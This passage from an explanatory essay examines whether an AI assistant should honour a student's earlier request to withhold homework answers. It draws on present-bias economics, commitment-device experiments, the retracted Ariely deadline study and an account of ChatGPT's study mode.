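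Within the useful range, a lower k is better because she incurs it on every bad night. If a share p of evenings is bad, a limit with k = 2 is worth 3(1 − p) − 1.2p to her on Sunday, which is positive if fewer than about 71% of evenings are bad. An unbreakable limit is worth 3(1 − p) − 3p, which is positive only below 50%. This may partly explain why people so rarely commit themselves. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, Laibson (2015) makes the demand for commitment depend partly on how much the cost of a person's time varies, and finds that the drawbacks of commitment often outweigh the benefits people see in it.

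The misprint in problem 4 is an easier case. If the problem is unsolvable, she still puts in 10 units of effort but learns nothing. For any k below 10, she would want to get out on Wednesday and would have agreed on Sunday. Present bias causes no disagreement because there is no later benefit for her to discount.

Lena needs an exit cost because the assistant couldn't verify a condition such as "no answers unless I'm ill". *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models this problem with a saver who will need money more urgently at some times than at others, but will always want to spend too much. If an outsider could observe the need, the saver could avoid temptation entirely by signing a contract that depended on it, but only the saver can observe it. Similarly, the assistant can't tell how tired Lena is, and on an ordinary night she has a motive to exaggerate.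 With an exit cost, the assistant doesn't have to judge, because she will accept a cost of 2 to get out of the commitment on a really bad night but not on an ordinary one.

Amador and colleagues solve the case with two levels of need. With a mild bias, savers can get exactly what they would have chosen in advance. With a stronger bias, some flexibility is still best, even though they will use it to spend more than they had planned. When β is at or below the ratio of the lower need to the higher, the best arrangement removes flexibility and treats both levels of need alike. Lena's useful range disappears in a similar way. If her β were 0.3, holding her to the work on an ordinary night would take a k above 5.5, which is too high for a bad night.

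Their work also counts somewhat against exit costs. An exit cost that burdens Lena and benefits nobody is waste, and when there are only two levels of need, the best arrangement never includes one. When need varies continuously, they find that under certain conditions the best device is a minimum-savings rule, which requires people to save a certain amount and lets them do as they like with the rest. The homework equivalent might be an allowance, such as the answers to any two problems a week with no reason required. Lena could use it on a bad night without a penalty. She might also use it up on an ordinary night, and the assistant would have to refuse her a third answer that week.

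### Knowing yourself almost well enough

How Lena sets her limit depends on how present-biased she expects to be. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish *naive* people, who think they won't be present-biased in future, from *sophisticated* people, who predict their bias correctly. A *partly naive* person expects some bias but underestimates it.

They illustrate the difference with a report that someone must write on one of the next four Saturdays, missing that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is 0.5.

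- The naive person skips the work in week 1, because missing a film worth 5 next week feels like a loss of only 2.5, against 3 today. The same reasoning repeats each Saturday, and they end up missing the best film.
- The sophisticated person foresees that in week 3 they would put the report off again and miss the film worth 13. In week 2, that prospect feels like a loss of 6.5, so they give up the film worth 5 and write the report.

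Sophistication helped here without any device, but it can also hurt. In a second example, the person has a coupon for only one of the four films. The naive person holds out until the third week. The sophisticated person knows they will give in before the best film arrives, so they see no point in waiting and use the coupon on the worst one. Similarly, a student who is sure she will look up the answer by Wednesday has less reason to struggle with the problem on Monday. A limit she trusts would restore that reason.

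A fully naive Lena would not have asked for a limit, because she would have expected to do the work. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that researchers have, for this reason, taken demand for commitment devices as evidence of sophistication. But her request shows only that she expects some temptation, and she may still misjudge how strong it will be.

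Suppose she believes her β is 0.65 when it is really 0.6. On Sunday she predicts that working on Wednesday will feel like −10 + 0.65 × 15 = −0.25, so she expects an exit penalty of 0.5 to keep her working. On Wednesday, working feels like −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1, so she accepts the penalty and takes the answer. This leaves her worse off than if she had set no limit.

Knowing herself better can make this worse. If she believed β was 0.7, she would expect to work unaided, set no limit and lose nothing by it. If she believed it was 0.61, she would think she needed a k just over 0.85 and might choose 0.9, which also fails and costs her more. Only when she gets β right, or guesses too low, does she set a limit that holds. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009), in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, reach the same conclusion in a more general model of people trying to avoid a harmful product. The worst outcome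 comes from understanding one's preferences almost perfectly while ruling out the true ones. (The economics paper *When Commitment Fails* argues that real people harm themselves in this way by choosing the wrong contract.)

In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, a higher self-imposed cost is also more expensive to set up, so people have a reason to choose the smallest one they think will work. Lena has less reason to do so, because raising k from 1.1 to 3 adds no burden on ordinary nights, when she doesn't get out of the limit. With k = 3, the limit would hold on those nights even if her β were as low as 0.47, and getting out would still be worth it on a bad night. If she is unsure how strong the temptation will be, she should set k higher than she expects to need.

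### When resisting is itself the cost

In the beta-delta model, an answer that Lena doesn't take does her no harm. That seems doubtful to anyone who has spent an evening not looking at something. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, offer a rival account in which her preferences never change but resisting temptation is unpleasant. They value a set of options A as:

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

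Here x and y can each be any option in A. The function u ranks the options as the person would if they could commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting each option is. The person later chooses the option with the largest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the chosen one.

For Lena, let u be 5 for working (15 − 10) and 0 for taking the answer, and let v be 0 for working and 3 for taking the answer. Working has a total score of 5 and taking the answer has a total of 3, so she works. But because she has to resist the answer, the evening is worth only 5 − 3 = 2 to her. It would have been worth 5 if the answer had not been available. If the answer's temptation value were 8, she would give in and end up with 0.

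The two accounts therefore disagree about who benefits from a limit. On the beta-delta account, a student has reason to remove an option only if she would otherwise take it, now or later. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, a student with enough willpower never to ask for the answer can still benefit from knowing she can't have it. Experimenters have since found that some people want a tempting option removed even though they go on to resist it.

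The accounts also disagree about limits that only rule out options a person wouldn't have chosen. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) describes a small compulsory pension that pays less than ordinary saving. If workers would still save something on top of it, the beta-delta model implies that the pension can only make them poorer. In the temptation model it may help them, because it reduces the most they could be tempted to spend. By the same logic, an assistant that will explain a method but never write out the whole solution might make the evening easier for a student who wouldn't have asked for either.

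Savings data give the temptation account some support. In a simple economy with both locked-up and accessible assets, beta-delta savers would hold only one kind, while Gul and Pesendorfer's savers would hold a mixture, as real homeowners with bank accounts do. But only the most tempting option counts in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, so locking one assistant doesn't help Lena if another is just as easy to use. The model's basic assumptions also rule out temptations that add up, but a student who has to turn down an answer after every hint might well find that they add up.

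### The ranking that the model takes for granted

Every judgment so far about what is better for Lena has used her ranking on Sunday. The beta-delta formula doesn't justify that choice, because it only describes how she weighs things on each day. Someone could accept all the arithmetic and still think Wednesday's weights are the right ones, in which case she should have no limit.

O'Donoghue and Rabin call welfare comparisons for such people "in principle problematic" but adopt what they call the long-run perspective. They imagine an extra day at the start on which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later days equally. They considered a stricter test, under which one outcome is better than another only if the person prefers it at every date, but thought it let an objection on a single day block something the person wants on nearly all the others. Working on an ordinary Wednesday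 would fail the stricter test, because Lena prefers it on Sunday but not on Wednesday. Heidhues and Kőszegi likewise give no weight to what the person wants at the moment of temptation, and *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) still judges borrowers' welfare by a long-run self without present bias.

Gul and Pesendorfer object that this separates what people choose from what is good for them. They avoid the problem by assuming that preferences don't change, so removing a temptation makes a person better off without any conflict between earlier and later preferences. But they too judge what is good for someone by choices made before the temptation arrives, which for Lena again means her choice on Sunday. Whether the earlier ranking deserves this priority is a moral question outside both models.

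The calculation also assumes that on Sunday she knows how much effort the work will take. Suppose she expects 10 but an ordinary evening takes 16. Working is then worth 0.6 × (15 − 16) = −0.6 even with Sunday's weights, so her later demand is right by the standard of her earlier request. With k = 3, she would still get out of the limit, since working would feel like −7, but an unbreakable limit would leave her stuck with her mistake.

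## Do commitment devices help students?

In the beta-delta model, making it slightly hard to back out keeps Lena at her calculus on an ordinary Wednesday, but making it very hard can hurt her on a bad night. Researchers have tested commitment devices on real students, ranging from deadlines that end all payment to contracts that nobody enforces. The benefits are mostly modest or uncertain, some of the strictest devices did harm, and the best-known study in favor of deadlines relied on false data.

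### A famous study and its retraction

*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, which Ariely and Wertenbroch published in 2002, was the standard reference for more than twenty years. They argued that people know they procrastinate and set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, but that these deadlines help less than some set by others. In one of the two main studies, 99 professionals on a course at MIT wrote three short papers. In the other, 60 students each proofread three texts over three weeks. Students with weekly deadlines corrected an average of 136 errors, compared with 71 for those whose texts were all due on the last day.

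The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the article on September 2, 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). The evidence came from Uri, Joe and Leif, three researchers who check other people's data on their blog, Data Colada. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they point out that the proofreading effect was 2.5 standard deviations, larger than the difference in height between men and women. They also found that 18 of the 20 people in the last-day group had a "twin" with exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three texts. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), they show that someone had altered 13 of the 49 final grades in the class that set its own deadlines, and that 12 of the changes favored the study's hypothesis.

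Wertenbroch says he never had the data. He accepts that much or all of the data is false, and he asked the journal for the retraction. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that the questions about them can't be answered from the surviving records.

In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 people from a university's participant pool. Participants had three weeks to proofread three texts. They earned 20 cents per error found and lost $2 for each day late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another could set its own, and a third had only the final date. About 90% of those who could set earlier deadlines did so. But the three groups didn't differ measurably in errors found, days late or money earned, and fewer than half of the participants handed in all three texts.

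This result rules out a huge effect but not a smaller, useful one. Hyndman and Bisin chose their sample size to detect effects as large as the published ones. With about 41 people per group, they were very likely to detect an effect only if it was around 0.7 standard deviations or more. The students in Berlin gained 0.34 from having an AI tutor throughout, and the replication could easily have missed a deadline effect of that size.

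Wertenbroch separates two claims that the article had joined together. That people will impose costly limits on themselves still looks well supported, and the replication found it again. That the limits improve their work now needs evidence from elsewhere. (Whether someone who asks for a limit really wants to be held to it is a further question, which the next section takes up.)

### Deadlines that end the task

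The same two economists had earlier tested stricter deadlines. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2014) paid students in New York to alphabetize lists of random character strings. Students had to sort each list in one sitting of at most two hours, and they earned nothing for a list finished after its deadline.

In the larger version, 197 students had two weeks to sort three lists at $15 each. Of these, 67 could set their own earlier deadlines, 69 were given evenly spaced deadlines, and 61 had only the final date. Students who could set their own deadlines completed the smallest share of their lists, significantly less than those with only the final date (p = 0.043). In the smaller version, 81 students had a week to sort one list for $20. Those who could set an earlier deadline finished somewhat more often, but the difference could easily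 be chance (p = 0.306).

Students finish less when they can choose their own deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin think this is because people with deadlines put off the work until shortly before them, then run out of time because they misjudged how hard the task was. The students had overestimated how many lists they would finish, which supports this explanation. Lena makes a similar mistake if she expects the work to take 10 units of effort and on an ordinary evening it takes 16.

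Bisin and Hyndman also fitted the beta-delta model to their data. For the single list, they estimated that the present-biased students had a severe β of 0.23. When they used when students attempted the list instead of when they finished it, the estimate rose to about 0.62, close to the 0.6 assumed for Lena. Much of what looks like weak will may therefore be poor forecasting. For three lists, they found no present bias, perhaps because a repeated task prompts people to make a plan. If that finding is right, students who set deadlines for three lists had no present bias to correct, and a week of similar calculus problems is more like the three lists than the single one. But the estimates depend heavily on modelling, because the researchers had to infer from survey answers which students were present-biased.

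Deadlines that experimenters imposed did no better. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), in *Field and online experiments on self-control*, found that evenly spaced interim deadlines lowered completion of a long task. Students could earn $95 by logging 75 hours of study at a set location within five weeks. According to Hyndman and Bisin, one group also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. About 40% of that group completed the task, compared with over 60% of the students who could spread the hours as they liked. Presumably a student who fell short in the second week had already lost the $95 and had no reason to continue, while one without quotas could still catch up.

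Neither experiment measured learning. Nobody learns much from alphabetizing gibberish, and Burger and colleagues counted hours in a study room.

### A locked course and a cap on distraction

Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity*, studied a web-development course with 946 learners on a self-paced learning platform in India. Five weeks after the course opened, the platform began to admit learners only during a two-hour window that they had booked, though they could stay past its end. Those who were active for at least 90% of the window earned an extra booking for the same day. The platform imposed the restriction, and learners chose only when to study.

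Over 25 days, 317 learners made 1,862 bookings that the researchers could check, and they turned up for 86.8% of them. Among 180 learners who studied both before and after the change, the average number of study days rose from 1.01 to 1.33 a week.

These figures are less impressive in detail. "Turning up" meant more than one minute of activity, and learners studied for at least half the time in only 54.9% of the windows. The rise from 1.01 to 1.33 amounts to about one more day of study every three weeks, and the median learner gained only half as much. Most bookings also involved hardly any precommitment, because learners made 87.5% of them on the day itself, perhaps often when they already felt like studying. They kept 74% of the bookings they made one day ahead and 62.5% of those they made two days ahead, though the second figure is only 10 bookings out of 16. Lena's request on Sunday is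 for an evening three days away, which is further ahead than the platform allows.

The larger problem is that learners were not randomly assigned to the lock. Most had finished the course before the lock was introduced, so the 180 were those still working on it who accepted the new rule. They had been studying on fewer days than the learners who never booked (1.01 a week against 1.29), and they may have been about to speed up anyway to finish. Anyone who encountered the lock and gave up would have dropped out of the comparison. Meenakshi V and colleagues also compared each learner's activity with that in an earlier course that had no booking, and found a much larger gain of 1.37 days a week. But the earlier course was 97.7% complete by then, so activity in it was bound to fall. Across all 810 learners who had taken both courses, the difference was close to zero.

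People who book a study time usually show up at least briefly. Among those who stay, a lock of this kind may go with somewhat more regular study, but the data can't show that the lock is the cause. Meenakshi V and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone learned more.

Patterson (2018) found a stronger result in an online course experiment that let students set a daily cap on the time they spent on internet distractions. According to Meenakshi V and colleagues' summary, the cap raised study time by 24% and course completion by 40%. It is probably the closest device in this section to Lena's request, because the student sets the cap before the temptation arrives, and it restricts something tempting without changing when the work is due.

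### Points for leaving the phone alone

Pocket Points is a phone app that rewards students for not using their phones. A student opens it in an academic building, locks the phone and collects points for discounts at local and online shops. The student can also commit to a period of at least ten minutes and receive a larger lump sum if the phone stays locked throughout. Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2023), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, call this a soft commitment because the student can unlock the phone at any moment. Under Bryan and colleagues' definition, it is a hard commitment, though a very mild one, because unlocking early forfeits the lump sum.

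Aksoy and colleagues recruited 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University in autumn 2017 and asked roughly half of them, chosen at random, to install the app. Students could delete it immediately. Among the 724 who completed the end-of-semester survey, the request raised the share who used the app at least once by 31 percentage points and the share who used it more than once a week by 13 points.

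Students whom the researchers asked to install the app felt 0.13 standard deviations less distracted by their phones in class. Their grades were 0.05 to 0.07 points higher on a four-point scale, just short of statistical significance. The estimate was a little larger and more precise, at 0.07 to 0.08 points, when Aksoy and colleagues left out courses that students had failed or not completed. The app may have shifted effort as well as adding to it, because these students spent less time studying on campus outside class.

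Those averages include many students who ignored the request. To estimate the effect of using the app, Aksoy and colleagues in essence divided the difference between the groups by the difference in use:

- Counting anyone who used it at least once: 0.13 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.42 standard deviations less distraction
- Counting only those who used it more than once a week: 0.13 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 1 standard deviation less distraction

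The second figure is based on the assumption that occasional use has no effect. If students who opened the app now and then also benefited, their gains are wrongly attributed to regular use and the figure is too high. The same applies to the estimate that regular use raises grades by half a point. The estimated effect on distraction, about 0.4 standard deviations, is more believable, although it still depends on students' own reports.

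The study's design also can't separate the effect of the commitment from that of the discounts. When Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025) published it in a journal, they changed "Commitment" in the title to "Commitment and Incentives". Lena's assistant can't offer discounts, so she has reason to expect less from her request.

### Plans and contracts that nobody enforces

The weakest commitment devices only have students write something down. Meenakshi V and colleagues cite one experiment in which asking online learners to write a concrete study plan raised course completion by roughly 29%. But in the experiment that most resembles their own scheme, Baker, Evans and Dee (2016) randomly invited some of 18,043 online learners to schedule their lecture time in advance, and the invitation didn't make them more likely to persist with the course.

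The GenAI Contract applies the same idea to AI use. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* describes 217 students in an intermediate Python course who wrote rules for themselves in autumn 2025. In week 2, they stated what they wanted from the course and when they would or wouldn't use AI. They revisited the contract in weeks 5 and 11, after each midterm. The instructors told them nobody would enforce the contract and gave 1.5% of the course grade for filling it in, whatever they wrote.

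Some students set waiting times, ranging from 5 to 40 minutes. Others planned to use AI only when office hours weren't available. One planned to word prompts so that the AI would help without giving the answer, which is close to what Lena asks for. Unlike Lena, this student would have to remember to apply the rule in every prompt.

Of the 185 students who completed the last reflection:

- 58% said the contract had changed how they thought about using AI.
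- 25% had arrived with an approach of their own, and the contract mostly recorded it.
- 13% had forgotten about the contract between the check-ins.
- 11% had dropped their rules under pressure, such as starting an assignment too late.

The categories overlap, and all of them depend on what students chose to tell instructors who gave them credit for the reflection. There was no comparison group. The 32 students who skipped the last step may also have been the least attached to their rules. If all 32 had dropped their rules, the share who gave up under pressure would be 24% of the class instead of 11%. The 58% describes a change in thinking, and the researchers didn't compare the contracts with logs of AI use or marks on the supervised midterms, so nobody knows whether the contract changed what students typed or learned.

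The beta-delta model doesn't account for the 13% who forgot. In the model, Lena always remembers her plan and breaks it because the effort is too great. These students kept their rules in a Google Doc that they opened three times in a semester, while the AI they were tempted to use was in another window. Several asked for weekly check-ins or constant reminders. Others wanted the software to help enforce their rules. One suggested an AI that asks questions before it gives the correct code, and another suggested a feature that lets students set a screen-time limit on their AI. These are only a handful of suggestions from one course, but they came from students who had tried relying on willpower for a semester.

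### Stricter limits didn't work better

The table lists the devices roughly from the strictest to the loosest.

| Device | What happened to students who broke it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-set deadlines for sorting three lists | No pay for that list | Final date only | Fewer lists completed |
| Imposed weekly study quotas | They presumably lost the whole $95 | Final date only | About 40% finished, against over 60% |
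| Booked study slots | They couldn't enter the course | The same learners earlier, no random assignment | 1.33 study days a week, against 1.01 |
| Self-set cap on internet distractions | They reached a daily limit | No cap | 24% more study time, 40% higher completion |
| Self-set deadlines for proofreading | They lost $2 a day | Final date only | No measurable difference |
| Phone app with rewards | They lost some points | No request to install it | 0.13 SD less distraction, grades perhaps slightly higher |
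| Invitation to schedule lectures | Nothing | No invitation | No gain in persistence |
| Personal contract for AI use | Nothing | Nobody | 58% reported a change in thinking |

The two devices with the harshest consequences did the most harm. A student who missed the deadline for a list lost the $15 for that list, and one who fell short of a weekly quota presumably lost the whole $95. By contrast, a student who unlocks a phone early loses a few points and can start again an hour later. This fits the model, in which penalties for backing out can be too high, but only loosely because the tasks differ so much. The scheduling invitation suggests that having no consequence isn't reliable either.

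The cap on distractions and the phone app have the best evidence, since both were tested in experiments that point toward a benefit. Each restricts a specific temptation and takes effect when the student might give in. The contract for AI use did not take effect at that moment, and students noticed that it didn't. Lena's request has both features, as long as she makes it in the chat where she will later ask for the answer. But two experiments are a small basis for a rule, and one of them also gave students discounts.

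Meenakshi V and colleagues think their scheme succeeded where the invitation failed for another reason: the lock was binding, the platform checked attendance, and every learner had to go through it. This is possible, but the invitation failed in a randomized trial with 18,043 people, while the lock succeeded in a comparison among volunteers. The weaker study design could explain the better result just as well as the stronger lock could. They say the next step should be a randomized trial comparing binding schedules with suggestions.

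### Withholding answers is different from scheduling work

Most of these devices affect when students work or how long they keep at it. Lena is asking for a limit on how she works. She can do the calculus on Monday or at 11 pm on Wednesday, or leave it unfinished, but the assistant won't do it for her.

A student with a chatbot can meet any schedule by copying. A Wednesday evening deadline gives Lena a reason to finish problem 4 by then, and the quickest way to finish it is to ask for the answer. One of the students with an AI contract described using AI to submit assignments on time after starting them far too late. A commitment device that gets more homework in by the deadline could therefore leave students knowing less, and researchers who counted only submissions or active days would record it as a success.

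A limit on answers would tend to produce the opposite error. Some students would get stuck and hand in less, so the limit would look like a failure by the measures that most of these experiments used, even if the students did better in an exam. GPT Tutor is a partial precedent, since it removed most of the harm that GPT Base did to later exam grades, but the researchers imposed its limit on answers and the students couldn't lift it. In the experiments where students set their own limits, those limits concerned deadlines, distractions and study times rather than answers.

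Researchers could run a trial in which students say, before a problem set, whether they want the assistant to withhold answers even if they later ask for them. The researchers would honor a random half of those requests, let the other students have answers on demand, and give everyone an exam without AI a few weeks later. Comparing only the students who asked for the limit would separate the effect of holding them to it from differences between students who ask for it and those who don't.

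## Does asking for a limit show a wish to be held to it?

The case for refusing Lena on Wednesday assumes that on Sunday she had thought about being refused and wanted it. She may just have been in a virtuous mood, or thought that a good student asks for hints only. Economists face the same problem when they treat demand for commitment contracts as evidence of self-knowledge, and newer experiments suggest that this inference is weak.

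### Gym members who agreed to opposite contracts

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, ran an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more than the first, so the obvious reason to choose it is to push oneself to go. About 49% chose the second option, compared with 64% when the threshold was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

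On a separate page, members chose between a certain $80 and $80 paid only if they went *fewer* than 12 times. Between 27% and 34% took such a contract, depending on the threshold. Carrera and colleagues found that about half of those who took a "more" contract also took a "fewer" contract, even at the same threshold. A few people may really want to exercise less, but nobody can sensibly want to be held both to at least 12 visits and to at most 11.

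One explanation is that people make mistakes, because it is hard to work out what a contract like this is worth. Mistakes distort yes-or-no choices more than one might expect. Carrera and colleagues give an illustration in which 5% of people really want a contract and 10% of choices are mistakes. In that case, 4.5% of people accept because they want the contract and 9.5% accept by mistake, so only about a third of the 14% who accept want it.

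The other explanation is a wish to please. Some people accept a limit because they like saying yes, feel some pressure to, or trust that a researcher wouldn't offer them something useless. Being observed seems to matter too. In *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, Exley and Naecker (2017) report that people want these devices more when others can see their choice.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of the overlap. When the researchers dropped members who had failed a basic attention or comprehension check or made an obviously bad choice, take-up of the "fewer" contracts fell only from 31% to 30%. Members don't seem to have misread "fewer" as "more" either, since those who expected to make many visits thought they were less likely to meet the terms of a "fewer" contract.

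### Measuring self-knowledge without a contract

Carrera and colleagues measured self-knowledge separately from the contracts to find out whether the people who took "more" contracts understood themselves. They asked members how often they would go if paid various amounts per visit, and how much each payment scheme was worth to them.

Someone who expects to go 8 times and has no self-control problem should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at $11, the additional $3 is what she would pay for the push to go more often. The researchers call this the behavior change premium:

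premium = (extra value of the higher rate ÷ increase in the rate) − average visits forecast at the two rates

Mistakes can make this number too high or too low, so they tend to cancel out across many people. This doesn't happen with the contract choices, because someone who doesn't want a contract can only err by accepting one.

The average premium was $1.20 for each extra dollar per visit. This excludes the step from no payment to $1, which members seem to have overvalued partly because they liked being offered something. So members knew, to some extent, that they would go less often than they wanted. But they underestimated the problem, as partially naive people do in the beta-delta model. Without payment, they expected to make 11.5 visits but made 7.2.

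This self-knowledge was only weakly related to who took the contracts. Members whose premium was one standard deviation higher were only about 2 percentage points more likely to take a "more" contract. In later rounds, the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the members their own attendance records and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. This raised the average premium from $0.66 to about $2 but lowered take-up of the "more" contracts by 8 percentage points. Presumably these members had realized that they might miss the target and lose the $80, as 35% of those who took a contract did.

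Just over half of the people who took a "more" contract turned down the opposite one, and some of them may have wanted to be held to the one they took, although their premiums were no higher than anyone else's. Being given the 12-visit contract increased visits whether or not members had wanted it, by about 3.5 among those who had and about 4 among those who hadn't. So even if a limit on answers got Lena to do her calculus, that wouldn't show that she had wanted the limit.

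Lena's request is stronger evidence than these contracts in one respect. The gym members responded to an offer that researchers had written, whereas Lena thought of the limit and typed it out herself, so she is less likely to have asked by mistake or to please someone. A student who ticks "hints only" at an app's suggestion is more like the gym members.

### Are the people who ask the people who need it?

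*Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) found that requests for a limit came mainly from people who didn't give in to temptation, which suggests that an assistant shouldn't treat the request itself as a sign of the problem. The study covered 389 grocery shoppers in low-income neighborhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, who didn't know they were in an experiment. They ordered food for free delivery a week later, and the delivery person surprised them with a chance to swap up to four items. About 46% swapped something, and on average the new selections had less fruit and vegetables and more calories.

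Before later deliveries, the shoppers could give up the chance to swap. Of those who had stuck to their first order, 60% did so, compared with 44% of those who had changed it. The offer had no measurable effect on what people ended up with, since most of those who gave up the chance would have kept to their orders anyway.

Sadoff and colleagues suspect that the shoppers with the biggest self-control problems were the least aware of them. Some shoppers may also have had good reasons to keep the option of swapping foods. The researchers estimated each shopper's tastes from the foods the shopper had never swapped, and by that standard, swapping left only half of the people who did it worse off.

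Work may be different from food. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people allocate real work over time and then offered them a commitment device. People who were more present-biased about the work were more likely to want the device. This is probably the best evidence for taking Lena at her word, because homework also takes effort. But the link was weak. According to Sadoff and colleagues, inconsistency in these choices explained only about 5% of the variation in demand for commitment, a correlation of roughly 0.2. Demand also dropped sharply once the device had even a small price.

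Together, these experiments suggest that a request for a limit is at best weak evidence that the student has trouble resisting answers. An assistant would learn more from how often she has asked for answers before.

### Wanting a limit but choosing a weak one

People can also sincerely want a limit but misjudge what it would take to hold them to it. *When Commitment Fails*, by the economist Anett John, describes a savings account that a rural bank in the Philippines offered to about half of 913 people. Those who opened one agreed to make regular deposits and chose a penalty that would go to charity if they stopped. About 27% of the people offered the account took it.

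Bank savings rose by an average of 429 pesos (about $10) per person offered the account, a large effect. But 55% of the savers defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the account was opened. Most savers either stopped at once or completed the plan. This counts against bad luck as the main explanation, because illness or lost income would have stopped people at various points. John argues that many defaulted because they had chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. Responses to the bank's offer of a second round suggested that a significant share had signed up by mistake the first time.

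Savers who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to open the account, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. The size of the penalty was therefore a better indicator of self-knowledge than the decision to open the account. A student could give the assistant similar information by saying how firmly it should refuse, for example whether it should give her the answer the third time she asks or wait until morning.

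Someone who never asks for a limit may still have a problem with temptation. Laibson gives the example of a person with a β of 0.7 who has a one-hour chore to do. The hour costs them between $0 and $40 depending on the day, or $20 on average, and each day of delay costs another $5. If they commit to doing the chore tomorrow, the expected cost is $20. If they can wait for an easy day, the expected total, including any delay, is about $16, even though they will procrastinate. A person who understood their own bias perfectly would therefore turn down the commitment.

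People who underestimate their bias see even less reason to commit, and in Laibson's calculations a setup cost of $5 removes most of the remaining demand. Laibson adds that people may still choose commitments that are free or nearly free. Asking an AI assistant to withhold answers is nearly free, so students who need a limit can easily ask for one, but so can students who haven't thought about it much.

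### What 330 students said an AI tutor should never do

Students often say they don't want AI to give them answers. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 students in grades 7 to 11 at three public schools in China about AI tutors for mathematics. When asked what they would want when stuck, 65.6% chose hints that would let them keep thinking, and only 3% chose the correct answer. In open-ended responses, 54.9% wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly.

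A remark like this is much weaker than an instruction to refuse, so it doesn't show that a majority wanted what Lena asked for. One of the questions was what an AI tutor should *never* do in a learning context, which encouraged students to name a prohibition. The students were describing a good tutor in general, and a student can hold that view without wanting to be refused on a particular evening. They also didn't say what the tutor should do if a student asked for the answer anyway. "Never give the answer directly" might only mean that the tutor shouldn't volunteer it.

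Another result from the survey supports the milder reading. When Li and colleagues asked what a tutor should do if it could detect that a student was stuck, 52.4% of respondents preferred small hints followed by gradually stronger help, and they didn't say where the help should stop.

The students also had little reason to answer otherwise. The survey was anonymous, but their teachers had passed on the invitation, and the students gave up nothing by disapproving of easy answers. The researchers point out that they measured expectations, not behavior. In the programming course, half of the students pressed the "See Solution" button.

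### What makes a request better evidence

A specific request is better evidence that a student wants to be held to it. If Lena asks for a limit on "this week's calculus problems," she knows when the work is due and can picture the evening when the limit will matter. If she says "AI shouldn't do my homework," she could be stating a plan, giving an opinion or repeating a teacher.

Even more important, Lena anticipated her later demand. By including "even if I ask for the answer" in her request, she at least described the conflict and said which side she wants the assistant to take.

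A request also deserves more weight if making it takes money or effort, though the experiments give this only qualified support. Many gym members agreed to opposite contracts even with $80 at risk, but the money came from the researchers, and fewer people take such contracts when they have to stake their own. A student might instead spend two minutes writing down why she wants the limit and when it should end. Unwillingness to do this would show little, because Laibson's calculations suggest that even people with a real problem may find a small burden too much.

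Offering a contract twice helps show who wants one, because people are unlikely to make the same random mistake twice. In the illustration where 5% of people want a contract and 10% of choices are mistakes, about a third of those who accept once want it, compared with about 81% of those who accept on two separate occasions, provided that the mistakes are independent. But someone who says yes to please will probably say yes again. *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (Suchy and Toussaert, 2024) sets out a plan to measure the same people's demand for commitment twice, using meal orders, because so little is known about how stable it is.

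Repeating a request means more if the person has learned something in between. Innovation Growth Lab's *Self-Control at Work* summarizes a year-long experiment that offered data-entry workers contracts that penalized low output and paid nothing extra for high output. The workers who responded to these contracts also tended to work harder as payday approached, a sign of present bias, and this link grew stronger with experience. Workers seem to have gradually learned whether they needed the contract.

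Lena made a specific request and foresaw her later demand, but she only had to write one sentence, and nothing in it suggests that she has tried such a limit before. If she had taken the answers all last week, done badly on a quiz and then written the same message, the assistant would have a better reason to believe she meant it, even if it had never refused her. The best evidence would be a second request the following Sunday, after the assistant had refused her on Wednesday and she had had time to decide whether she was glad of the refusal.

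## Is a study mode that can be switched off a commitment device?

Instead of writing her own instruction, Lena could have turned on a study mode that Sunday, such as ChatGPT's. A study mode that the student controls is at most a very soft commitment, because she can end it by deleting one word from the message box. Parents and universities can now impose firmer versions, but the student usually hasn't chosen those limits.

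### How ChatGPT's study mode works

Study mode uses the same models as ordinary ChatGPT but different system instructions, the text OpenAI adds to a conversation to tell the model how to behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company wrote these instructions with teachers, scientists and education specialists. They tell the model to ask guiding questions, give hints, adjust to the student's level and check understanding with quizzes. OpenAI used instructions instead of retraining so that it could make changes quickly, and accepted that the mode would behave inconsistently between conversations.

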